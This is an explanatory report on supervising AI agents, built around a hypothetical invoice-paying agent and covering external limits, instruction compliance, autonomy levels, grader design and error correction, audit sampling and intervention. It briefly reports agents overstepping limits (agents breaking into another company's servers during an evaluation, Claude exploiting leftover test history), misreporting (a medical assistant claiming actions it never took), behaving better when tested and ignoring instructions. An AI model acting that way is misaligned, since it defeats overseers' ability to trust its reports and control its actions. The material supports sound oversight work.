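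Errors that are hard to detect are often the expensive ones, so using averages can overstate what review saves. Suppose half of the shop's errors are duplicate refunds that cost $20, and reviewers catch 90% of them. The other half are frauds that cost $1,000, and reviewers catch 10%. The average error costs $510 and the average catch rate is 50%, so by the formula a $1 review saves $2.55. It actually saves 59 cents, because reviewers mostly catch the cheap errors. A firm should estimate the catch rate separately for the errors it most wants to prevent.

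The calculation also suits a shop that can absorb its losses. If one bad payment could bankrupt a firm, the firm should not accept a small chance of making one merely because it expects to gain on average.

### Limits outside the agent

A designer can put a limit in the agent's instructions, which the model may or may not follow, or in the systems around the agent, which enforce the limit whatever the model does. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose the second approach for whole applications. The designer writes a specification that includes a "behavioral envelope", which defines everything the application may do. Separate software then checks the agents' interactions against the envelope, so safety does not depend on an agent restraining itself.

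The simplest limit of this kind is a narrow credential, a key or password that gives the agent only limited access to a system. The invoice agent's credential could let it add payments to the batch but not release the batch or edit supplier records. The May guidance recommends short-lived credentials, which are less useful to a thief, and a verified identity for each agent. If the invoice agent has its own identity, its payments don't appear in the bank's log under the clerk's name. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* adds a list of permitted services, which would let the agent reach the bank and the order system but no other site.

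Spending caps work best when set at the bank or payment provider, where a fault in the agent can't change them. They also need to cover more than single payments. If the firm requires approval only above $1,000, the agent could pay the $8,400 invoice as nine payments of about $933. A daily cap for each supplier would stop that.

A test environment is a copy of the real system in which mistakes have no outside effect. The firm could run the agent there on last month's invoices, with a dummy bank connection, before letting it pay anyone. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* lists isolation and progressive deployment among the agencies' recommendations. The firm could deploy the agent progressively by starting with ten suppliers it knows well. Products such as NVIDIA's OpenShell keep coding agents in an isolated environment permanently and restrict which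 files, credentials and networks they can use.

Required stops are the approvals that remain after the sorting exercise. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, they are fixed points in the application where execution pauses until a person gives permission or supplies missing information. For payments, the stop should be built into the payment system, because a stop written only in the prompt works only if the agent follows the instruction.

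### How far agents follow written instructions

Written instructions are the easiest limits to set but the least dependable. Developers usually put them in a context file, a text file that a coding agent loads at the start of each session. A typical file describes the project, its conventions and what the agent must not touch.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked whether agents follow these files in real projects. They collected 621 versions of context files from 268 code repositories, and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents made while those versions were in effect. A language model extracted the instructions and wrote small programs to test whether a commit complied. The researchers could check 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant commit.

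Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions every time, 8.3% some of the time, and 37.3% never. Some of that split is due to limited data, because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits and a quarter had just one. But even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, agents followed 86.2% either always or never.

The individual percentages are rough, because only 67 of the 94 test programs the researchers inspected by hand correctly represented the instruction. Of the rest, some were too strict and others passed commits unrelated to the rule. The pattern matters more to a supervisor than the exact percentages. A few spot checks would give a fair idea of an agent's overall compliance if it ignored each rule occasionally, but when it always obeys some rules and never obeys others, a supervisor who checks one rule ten times learns nothing about the next. In a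 file with the study's mix of instructions, someone who tested three rules at random would find none of the rules the agent never follows about a quarter of the time.

Many instructions also leave no evidence of whether the agent followed them. A developer can tell an agent to run a checking tool before saving its work, but the saved files won't show whether it did. Security rules were especially hard to verify. Voria and colleagues could test only 18 of the 118 that were clear and actionable. They recommend pairing written instructions with automatic enforcement. For the invoice agent, "never pay a new account without approval" is a useful instruction, provided the payment system also blocks unapproved payments to new accounts.

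### Autonomy levels named after the user's role

Designers and buyers often want one label for all these choices. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) offer five levels to choose from, each named after what the user does. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. As an example, they describe how an agent with the same model and tools would handle the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, at each level.

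| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and acts only when invoked or approved | Plan and direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the plan and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads, and asks for expertise and preferences | Pause it and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
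| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or needs a sign-off | Specify in advance which actions need approval, then answer requests |
| 5 | Observer | Works alone throughout | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues place the approver near the top of their scale, at level 4, where the agent makes most decisions alone and asks about a few. This gives the approver looser control than in the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer needed approval for the action itself. Feng and colleagues warn that a disengaged approver may start rubber-stamping requests, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to gain more autonomy.

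The levels don't fit on-the-loop control very well. An observer can shut the agent down but can't correct it, and no level quite describes a clerk who lets the agent run but can cancel a single payment. The hypothetical firm's agent would be near level 4 for changed accounts and near level 5 for small payments. A firm that bought it as a "level 4 agent" would still need to know which actions needed approval.

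Other schemes use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares these levels with an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, which names each level after the AI's role. In that scheme, a "consultant" is a level 2 AI that contributes only when a person invokes it. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the consultant is the user at level 3, where the agent takes the lead. "Collaborator" is level 3 in Morris and colleagues' scheme and level 2 in Feng and colleagues'.

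Details can also get lost when others adopt a scheme. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, uses the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Its summary of level 5 describes a user who can only monitor the agent, and omits the off-switch that keeps the user in the loop. The word "user" also needs checking, because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI agent. An agent at level 1 or 4 could therefore have no person supervising it.

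Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, evaluators would run it without help and then add user involvement until it succeeded often enough. This mostly measures how much help the agent needs, which is close to measuring its capability, and they wanted to keep capability separate from level. A very capable agent that always asks before paying might pass without help and count as level 5.

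### How 17 developers oversee their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, looked at what users do with the controls they have. In July and August 2025, the three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers by video for about an hour each. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and grouped the answers into four forms of oversight.

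The first is a priori control, which means setting limits before giving the agent a task. One developer kept adding to a list of things the agent must never delete, and another called the instruction file the project's most important asset. Others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked, and one used an agent that another team had configured. Most relied on prompts more than on standing instructions.

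In co-planning, the developer and the agent work out the approach together. Developers drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices and broke large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. When an agent kept misunderstanding the task, one developer wrote the crucial part of the code and left the rest to the agent. Participants found it hard to judge how much detail to give. They often stated things that seemed obvious, such as which programming language to use, and still left out requirements that a colleague would have inferred.

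Participants rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never set out to read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked usually skimmed. Participants became suspicious when a run took unusually long or a conversation went on for too many turns. One participant found that redirecting an agent halfway through didn't get it back on track, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again.

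Post hoc review, checking the finished work, came up most often. Its thoroughness depended on the project. A developer working on a large established system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let an agent work freely on a prototype. Reviewers took a long time to understand code they hadn't written, and each time the agent fixed something, they had to reread all the code in case the fix had changed something else.

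To cope, developers took four shortcuts when reviewing:

- They checked the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know, such as an unfamiliar programming language.

Each shortcut saves effort because the person checks something easier than the work itself. Tests can be a good substitute if a person has reviewed them carefully, as some participants insisted, but a poor one if the same agent wrote both the code and the tests from the same misunderstanding. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, but two agents can miss the same problem, much as Anthropic's testers and classifier missed many of the same commands.

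One researcher at first saw these shortcuts as risky, while another saw them as a way of coping. The researchers settled on calling them necessary adaptations, since nobody can review everything an agent does. That fairly describes why people use the shortcuts, but interviews can't establish how many faults people miss by using them.

The sample limits how far the findings apply to other workplaces. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, on separate teams, partly because developers elsewhere worried about confidentiality agreements. The researchers recruited through professional contacts and sought out heavy users at well-resourced companies, where the cost of running agents hardly mattered. They also acknowledge that their questions about before, during and after shaped the four categories.

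The tasks were small as well. On production software, agents typically worked for between a few dozen seconds and a minute, so developers could wait for the result without monitoring. Monitoring was probably rare mainly because the tasks were so short. Luo and Leon-Garcia cite a coding agent that ran for 25 hours, and a developer who waits that long to check the result may have to discard a day's work.

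### When the work departs from the plan

Agreeing a plan with an agent takes one decision instead of hundreds, and users seem to engage with the plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them. But approving a plan controls the later work only if the plan is sound, its steps are specific enough and the agent keeps to them.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the first two conditions with 248 people recruited online. Participants used an agent in a simulation to do six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions as it worked, some could do both, and some could do neither.

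People were poor judges of flawed plans. In the three tasks where the agent's initial plan was flawed, participants' trust matched the plan's quality only 3% to 27% of the time, depending on the task and the group. The plans looked plausible, and many people trusted them. Editing improved the worst plan, which combined two transactions into one step, but it made perfect plans slightly worse. In one task, the share of correct results fell from about 90% to between 75% and 82% when people could edit a perfect plan.

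Even with top-quality plans, agents produced the right outcome only 66.7% of the time. The clearest failure came in a travel task. The plan was correct, but one step told the agent to select an itinerary, and it usually chose one that didn't match the user's requirements. The agent succeeded at most 6% of the time when nobody corrected its actions, and about 23% of the time when people could intervene during the work. Agents have improved since that study, but a plan step can still leave the important choice open. For example, an agent could complete the step "Confirm the supplier's bank details" by reading the new account number off the fraudulent invoice.

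Agents may also skip or reorder steps in a plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four different models. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduced the bug, fix the bug and check the fix, but nothing enforced it. Three of the four models tended to skip the reproduction test, and two often wrote it before looking for the relevant code. When the researchers moved the test to after the fix, one model kept writing it first. Models seemed to fall back on the routines they had learned in training, especially when a plan conflicted with those routines.

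Success was not good evidence that an agent had followed its plan. The two DeepSeek models often departed from the standard plan, yet one of them solved far fewer problems when it wasn't given one. The plan apparently helped even when the agent didn't follow it. On a harder set of problems, compliance was 13% lower on average.

Liu and colleagues suspect that a plan loses influence as a run gets longer, because the model has to weigh it against more and more files, error messages and earlier reasoning. When they repeated the plan every five steps, all four models solved more problems, though only one followed the plan more closely. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the software, not a user, supplied the plan. Current agents may be better at following plans they have drafted with a user, but a supervisor who relies on the plan should still check that the agent is following it.

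An agent can be right to depart from its plan. Some agents in the study ran the project's existing tests although the plan didn't mention them, which is good practice. Others failed on problems that they solved without a plan, because the plan required them to write a reproduction test and they wrote a wrong one. An agent that could never depart from its plan would repeat the planner's mistakes.

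So a supervisor needs to know which departures from the plan matter. An automated grader can help by listing departures, as in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), which compares the trace with the original plan and any later revisions. The few steps that protect against serious harm should not depend on the plan. The invoice firm can let its agent look up the order before or after the supplier, but the payment system should block payment to a changed account until a clerk has recorded a call to the supplier, regardless of the plan or whether the agent followed it.

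## Designing the tests and graders that judge an agent

An agent can stay within its limits and follow its plan and still do poor work. The building-supplies firm's clerk used to judge each payment while approving it. Once the agent pays suppliers on its own, the evaluator has to put that judgment into written criteria and test cases, and usually into an automated grader, before the agent has done most of the work. The evaluator then has to check that the grader's verdicts match those an expert would give.

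### How the evaluator's job changes

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Because of this volume, employees have turned instead to what the company calls meta-work, such as building tools that show what their agents are doing. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of their interactive Claude sessions, according to the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

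One of Anthropic's product design teams used to write short website copy, including the greetings on Claude.ai. In spring 2026 the team began using AI to write the copy and moved on to writing prompts and evaluations for Claude. Writers can tell whether a greeting sounds right by reading it, but to write an evaluation they have to explain what "sounds right" means, clearly enough for a colleague or a grader to apply it to future greetings. This is one team at a company that sells agents and uses them heavily, so it is weak evidence about how quickly other employers will follow.

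### Writing criteria that experts apply the same way

A good test task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers. The grading criteria, often called a rubric, should meet the same standard. Suppose the firm's first draft reads "The agent handles changed bank details appropriately." One accountant would pass an agent that emailed the supplier to confirm the change, while another would fail it because a fraudster may control that email address. They would have much less to disagree about if the criterion read "The agent pays a changed account only after the clerk has recorded a call to the number on file."

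Criteria that are each clear can still conflict. If an invoice is due today and the supplier's account has changed, the agent can't both pay on time and wait for the call to confirm the new account. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) found that when a rubric doesn't settle such conflicts, graders apply a rule of their own. Simpler models tended to choose the side that met more criteria, and even a leading reasoning model didn't state the assumption behind its choice. The firm should write down that confirming the account takes priority over paying on time.

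To find the remaining ambiguities, two experts can grade the same thirty or so runs separately and then go through every difference:

1. If one of them overlooked something in the run, correct the grade and leave the criterion alone.
2. If both saw the same evidence but read the criterion differently, reword it and attach the disputed run as an example.
3. If they want different things from the agent, ask whoever is responsible for the work to choose.
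4. Grade a fresh batch separately to see whether the disagreement has gone.

Grading separately matters because a person who starts from someone else's grades tends to comment on what stands out. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *OSWorld-Pro* when they collected more than 67,000 human labels on the individual steps of computer-operating agents. Labelling one task took 5 to 20 hours. Reviewers who read an annotator's finished labels made precise criticisms but couldn't cover everything. The researchers therefore had each reviewer label the task independently before the software highlighted where the two sets of labels differed.

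The independent labels agreed closely. Cohen's kappa was 0.94 for whether a step completed its goal and 0.85 for whether the goal was feasible. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Disagreement between model graders can help locate an ambiguous clause, but somebody who knows the work still has to say which reading is correct. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tried to automate this process by having five models grade the same work and an editor model rewrite whatever they disagreed about, using three sets of human-graded text. On news summaries, the rewriting made the graders agree more with each other, but their agreement with human experts showed no detectable change. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to count as an effect.

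### Criteria that change as people read

Evaluators rarely get the criteria right before seeing any output. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that developers kept revising their criteria as they graded, which researchers call criteria drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) points out that many evaluation tools still prompt users for all the criteria at the start.

Revising criteria doesn't always improve them. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts wrote criteria from their own knowledge, then added others about formatting and readability after seeing outputs. They may have noticed something they had forgotten, or been reacting to those particular examples. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people rated chatbot answers over several rounds. They became more familiar with the criteria but not clearly more accurate, and at times they gave more credit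 for length and apparent effort than for factual accuracy.

An evaluator can allow for drift in the criteria by dating each version and testing each new one on runs that didn't prompt the change. Old runs also need regrading after a revision, or the firm can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better agent or an easier standard. A proposal to relax a criterion deserves particular suspicion if the main argument is that the agent keeps failing it.

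### Building the test cases

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. The invoice firm could use last year's duplicate payments, invoices with missing order numbers, and the $8,400 fraud. Each case needs a starting state and a known correct solution that passes every check, to prove that the task is possible. The set should also include suppliers who really changed banks. Otherwise, an agent that refused every changed account would get full marks.

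The firm should test the agent in the configuration it will run in. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that a test result applies to the whole configured system, which includes the model, the software around it and the environment it acts in. A new tool, a rewritten prompt or a wider permission can change the agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same, so each is a reason to rerun the tests. Each run also needs a clean copy of the test environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the history left by earlier attempts.

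Agents vary from run to run, so running each test case once gives only weak evidence of reliability. An agent that handles a certain kind of invoice correctly 75% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. The chance of at least one success is a suitable measure for a tool whose user can pick the best of several drafts, but a firm that is paying suppliers needs to know the chance that every attempt succeeds.

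A low score may result from a flawed test. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after these faults were fixed and the model ran with less restrictive software around it.

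### Grading the result, the trace or both

A grader should check the final state of the world rather than the agent's description of it. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the grader should look for a reservation in the airline's database. Ordinary code does this well, and can just as easily check that the firm paid the account on file. But code can be too strict when there are several acceptable answers. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which compared graders with expert labels on more than 1,300 runs by web-browsing agents, found that rule-based checks rejected many valid runs. A language model handles varied answers better, for example when judging whether an email to a supplier is clear and polite.

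Experts also differ on how much of the trace to grade. Anthropic advises against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designer didn't foresee. Wang and colleagues want more attention to the route. Grading only the result gives zero both to an agent that fails at the first stage of a long task and to one that fails at the ninth. It can also reward cheating, and they cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into another company's servers during an evaluation to get information that would help them score well.

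An evaluator can follow both pieces of advice by grading the result by default and adding trace checks for specific reasons. One reason is that an agent could do harm that the final state doesn't show, such as copying supplier records to an outside site. Another is that an agent can get the right result by luck. If every invoice in a test batch is genuine, an agent that never looks up the supplier will still pay the right accounts, and an evaluator can tell only from the trace that it would have paid the fraudster too. In both cases the grader should rely on the tool calls, not on the agent's stated reasoning.

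### How well automated graders agree with experts

In several recent studies, language-model graders agreed with people on about nine verdicts in ten. Agreement was 89% on whole tasks by phone-operating agents in *iOSWorld* (2026). On individual criteria, it was 91.8% in *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) and 95.7% in *iPrefBench* (2026). In *ClawTrack* (2026), a grader scored 50 turns from agents' traces and agreed with the average of three experts (kappa 0.85) about as closely as the experts agreed with each other (kappa 0.87).

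These studies generally gave the graders detailed, task-specific criteria. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), for example, graders with written notes on what each task required reached kappas of 0.84 to 0.92. A grader told only to "decide whether the agent did well" might do much worse. A larger model isn't necessarily a better grader, either. In *iOSWorld*, larger models agreed with people no more often than smaller ones did, and one stood out for rejecting too much.

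A grader can have a high average score and still do poorly in one area. Wang and colleagues had graders assess each step of an agent's run, and scored the graders against the human labels. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and give equal weight to the "yes" and "no" answers, so a grader can't do well just by always giving the more common answer.

| Judgment about a step | Independent human reviewer | Best automated grader |
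|---|---|---|
| Which goal it was aimed at | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Whether that goal was feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Whether it made progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Whether it completed the goal | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The grader was nearly as good as a person at recognising finished tasks but much worse at recognising impossible ones. People labelled 15.3% of the goals infeasible, while the grader labelled only 5.1%. So an agent that correctly stops because a supplier has no record on file might lose marks for giving up. But the grader was far cheaper. Grading all the runs cost about $250, while the human labelling took more than 5,000 hours.

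Other graders are lenient. In *Agent-ValueBench*, three psychologists scored 100 runs without seeing the grader's scores. They disagreed with the grader most often over criteria that the agent had only partly met, giving one point out of two where the grader gave two. It would be a serious error to give an agent full credit for doing only half of a criterion such as "confirms the account by phone and records the call".

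Percentage agreement is also misleading when failures are rare. If 4% of runs fail, a grader that passes every run agrees with the experts 96% of the time but catches none of the failures. An evaluator needs to know both the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of failed runs it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of good runs it passes.

### Correcting the grader's count

If a grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 8% of an agent's runs, the true failure rate is about 4%. The table shows why, using 1,000 runs as an example.

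| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run failed | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Run was good | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The grader flags 80% of the 40 failed runs, which is 32. It also flags 5% of the 960 good runs, which is 48. So 60% of its flags are false alarms, simply because there are so many more good runs than bad ones. To work back from the flags to the failures:

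**true failure rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Here the corrected failure rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 4%. The numerator subtracts the false alarms the grader would raise if every run were good. The denominator adjusts for the failures the grader misses and for the fact that failed runs can't produce false alarms. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated graders.

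The formula corrects only the total. To find out which 32 of the 80 flagged runs really failed, someone has to read them. The formula also assumes the experts' labels are correct, so any mistake the experts share carries over into the corrected total.

To get the two percentages, experts label a set of runs without seeing the grader's verdicts. When failures are rare, specificity needs far more care than sensitivity. If specificity were 93% instead of 95%, the same 8% flag rate would imply a failure rate of 1.4%. At 97%, it would imply 6.5%. Below 92%, the formula gives a negative failure rate, which means the estimates are inconsistent or sampling error is too large for the result to be useful.

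Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty. Suppose the firm estimated sensitivity from 50 failed runs and specificity from 200 good ones, then graded 1,000 more. The 95% interval for the failure rate would be 0 to 8.3%, which is too wide to be very informative. With 2,000 labelled good runs instead of 200, the interval would narrow to between 1.6% and 7.0%. A firm that can't label that many runs may learn more by reading a random sample itself.

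If sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, the grader flags good and bad runs at the same rate and the formula divides by zero. Real graders can come close to this. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a grader judge two models' answers to biology questions. The formula's denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's.

That difference is a problem for anyone who measures a grader's error rates once and reuses them. Lee and colleagues show that reuse is safe if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether the work is right. In Fiedler's biology test, the mistakes also depended on which model had done the work. As a result, a comparison that used one model's error rates for both models gave the wrong answer, with high confidence, about which was more accurate.

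The invoice firm could run into this after an update. Suppose the new version of its agent also fails 4% of the time, but its writing style leads the grader to flag more good runs, so specificity drops from 95% to 90%. The grader now flags 12.8% of runs. If the firm still uses the old specificity, the formula gives a failure rate of 10.4%, and the firm might withdraw an agent that is no worse than the last one. The firm should therefore have experts label some runs from each new version. It could also use those labels in PPI++, a method that starts from the failure rate that the experts found and adjusts it using the grader's verdicts on the unlabelled runs. PPI++ performed better in Fiedler's simulations when graders were poor.

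The grader can change as well. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated this in two ways, by swapping in a smaller model and by rewriting the prompt so that the grader chose the lower score in borderline cases. An evaluator can detect such changes by regrading a fixed set of labelled runs every month. Because the runs stay the same, a lasting shift in their scores has to come from the grader.

### Auditing a random sample

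Sometimes an expert reads a batch of runs and finds nothing wrong. That doesn't prove a failure rate of zero, but it does put a limit on how high the rate could plausibly be. If an expert finds no failures in n randomly chosen runs, then with 95% confidence:

**failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n**

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so 300 clean runs give a limit of about 1%. An agent that fails at a rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of n clean runs in a row. For 300 runs, that chance is about 5% at a failure rate of 1%, and lower at any higher rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The rule slightly overstates the limit for small samples, so ten clean runs give 30% by the rule and 26% by exact calculation.

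One failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the firm then fixes the fault, it has to start the count again with new runs, because the old runs tested a different agent.

The sample has to be random and should come from real work as well as tests. Current models often suspect they are being tested, so an agent may behave better on test cases than on real invoices. The runs also need to be reasonably independent. If the firm reads 300 payments from one quiet afternoon, it learns little about a fault that appears only at the end of the month.

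A low overall failure rate can hide a high rate in the cases that matter most. Only about 5 of the firm's 200 weekly invoices involve a new or changed account, so a random sample of 300 would contain seven or eight. Even if the agent handled all of those correctly, its failure rate on such invoices could still be as high as a third. The firm should sample these payments separately and read every one for the first few months.

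The rule also assumes that readers notice every failure. If they catch half, the limit doubles to 2%. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, 300 apparently clean runs would show only that the failure rate was below about 7%. A firm can estimate its readers' catch rate by safely planting errors, known as seeded faults.

Sampling can't practically establish that a disaster is very rare. To show that an agent makes a ruinous payment less than once in 10,000 runs, an expert would need to read 30,000 runs without finding one, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each. Setting a limit in the payment system protects against such payments with far less work.

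### Human-on-the-Bridge

ProofAgent Harness, an open-source testing system released in May 2026, puts most of the human work at the start. Bousetouane (2026) calls the human expert's role "Human-on-the-Bridge". The expert describes the agent's field and its risks, decides which qualities to measure, and sets the scoring rules. The expert can also add "traps", planned attempts to make the agent misbehave. After this setup, the expert doesn't review each response or intervene in the tests.

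Software does the rest. One model picks suitable traps and plans a conversation, and another plays a difficult user, adapting each message to what the agent has already said. In the published tests, each conversation lasted 25 turns. Three "jurors" then read the whole transcript: one strict, one lenient, and one that looks for hidden weaknesses. Each gives scores out of ten and cites the turns that justify them. If the scores differ too much, the jurors see each other's reasons and score again. The system takes the median and produces a report that marks severe or disputed findings for a person to check.

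The jurors can catch problems that no single reply reveals because they read whole transcripts. In one test, a medical assistant said it had escalated a patient's case and added a clinical note, but the transcript contained no tool call for either action.

Bousetouane tested agents in four fields: medical triage, privacy and security, code generation, and customer support. Each agent ran on two models, and Bousetouane scored each of the eight combinations with two harnesses, one powered by a large model and the other by a model small enough to run on a local computer. The overall scores from the two harnesses were within 0.4 points of each other in seven of the eight combinations, which suggests that a cheap local model can handle routine retesting.

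The eighth, a customer-support agent, was asked to write a story about a bad support call and produced one that confirmed a customer's card details. The small model accepted the fictional framing and gave the run 9.0, while the large model gave the same transcript 6.6. For agents built on that model, customer support ranked best of the four fields under the small harness and worst under the large one.

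The experiment compared automated scores only with other automated scores. No human experts graded the transcripts, so the seven close results could reflect shared mistakes. The jurors add little independence, since they can be one model with three sets of instructions. Because the final score is the median, one juror's 4 doesn't lower it when the others give 9, although the report records the dissent. Bousetouane also didn't test the main claim behind the human role, that an expert's preparation improves the evaluation. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which develops the system.

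### Failures the criteria never named

The most serious objection to this approach is that a grader checks only what someone thought to ask about. An evaluator who stops reading outputs will see good scores even when the agent does something harmful that no criterion covers. Criteria drift supports the objection, because it shows that people discover much of what they care about by reading outputs. The objection also applies to ProofAgent's report, since a failure that no juror notices never reaches the expert.

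Suppose the firm's agent starts revealing the firm's cash shortages in its emails to suppliers. The agent still passes the tests because every payment is correct and every email is polite. The firm's owner would be appalled, but nobody had thought to write a rule against discussing the firm's finances with suppliers.

Evaluators are usually advised to keep reading a sample of transcripts. When the UK's AI Security Institute reviewed transcripts from its own agent tests, it found that several agents often gave up on hard tasks, with about 30% of their messages stating in some form that the task was impossible. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a tool call in every turn. A pass rate would have recorded these failures but neither explanation for them. Anthropic doesn't take scores at face value until someone has read some of the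 transcripts.

Reading a random sample of runs works well for finding common failures. An evaluator who reads 60 random runs has a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects one run in 20, but only a 6% chance of seeing one that affects one run in 1,000. Reading runs that look odd, such as those that took unusually long or on which two graders disagreed, improves the chances of finding something new. The evaluator should keep those runs apart from the random sample, because runs chosen for looking odd can't be used to estimate the overall failure rate.

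The reader also has to recognise the problem, and the rating sheet can make this harder by directing attention to the criteria already on it. It helps to read each run first without the sheet and note anything the firm would not want a customer or supplier to see. A reader who finds the remark about cash can add a criterion and a test case, then run the revised grader over the stored traces to learn how many other suppliers received a similar remark. Rarer failures will mostly be found through complaints or live monitoring.

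## Watching running agents and stepping in

Limits and tests don't stop every failure, so a person has to catch some while the agent is working. To deal with a failure, the supervisor has to notice it, understand it, decide what to do, interrupt the agent, repair the damage and let the work resume. A clerk who refuses a payment at a permission prompt can skip most of these steps, because the payment hasn't gone through yet. When the clerk is on the loop instead, the agent has usually moved on to other actions by the time the clerk reacts.

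### From noticing a problem to restarting the agent

Suppose a timber merchant sends the building-supplies firm reminders about unpaid invoices and reattaches each invoice under a new reference number. The agent treats every reminder as a new invoice and pays it. At ten past two, the clerk opens the payment list.

Whether the clerk notices two $640 payments to the merchant depends partly on how the screen arranges them. A list in order of submission might put thirty other payments between them, while a list grouped by supplier would put them side by side. The clerk also needs to know that the monitoring program is working, because a morning without alerts could mean either that nothing went wrong or that the program crashed. A regular "still running" signal lets the clerk rule out a crash.

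Understanding takes longer, because the clerk has to find out why the agent paid twice, whether it has done the same elsewhere and what it is about to do. Researchers who study pilots and control-room operators use the term situation awareness for knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what it will probably do next. The clerk needs a quick way to get from a payment to the email that prompted it, and a search that finds other payments with the same pattern. The search finds six duplicates in today's batch and four in yesterday's, which the bank has already released. Two more reminders are waiting in the inbox.

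The clerk then weighs how fast the harm is growing against the disruption of stopping the agent. Shutting it down might make the firm late in paying forty genuine invoices. A control that blocks payments but lets the agent keep matching invoices to orders would disrupt less. The clerk also needs the authority to use that control, because having to find a manager first would slow the reaction.

A stop button may not stop everything an agent has started. Halting the model prevents its next tool call, but commands already running can continue, as can any helper agents it launched or jobs it scheduled for the evening. The firm should rehearse a stop to find out which of these the button covers. Withdrawing the agent's bank credential is cruder, but it blocks everything that uses that credential, including any helper agent the clerk didn't know about.

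To make the repair, the clerk needs a list of everything the agent has changed since the records were last right. The clerk can easily cancel today's six payments, but the agent may also have marked orders as paid and sent payment notices to the merchant, and cancelling a payment doesn't reverse either of these. Yesterday's four payments have left the bank, so the clerk has to ask the merchant for a refund or a credit.

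Restarting the agent raises the same problem that the MIT engineers met when control passed between the operator and the computer, because the state of the work changed during the takeover. The agent's working memory still contains six successful payments that no longer exist. The clerk can describe the changes to the agent or start a new session that reads the current state from the payment system. A new session is often better when the agent's own reasoning caused the error, because that reasoning would otherwise stay in the model's context. Before the restart, someone also has to fix the cause, for example by making the payment system refuse a second payment against the same order. The clerk can then check the next few payments more closely than usual.

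### What alerts and summaries leave out

Alerts, like grading criteria, cover only the problems someone anticipated. The firm's rule for changed account numbers would not have flagged the duplicate payments, because the agent sent them to the right account. An agent that mistakes a reminder for an invoice would also have no reason to stop and ask.

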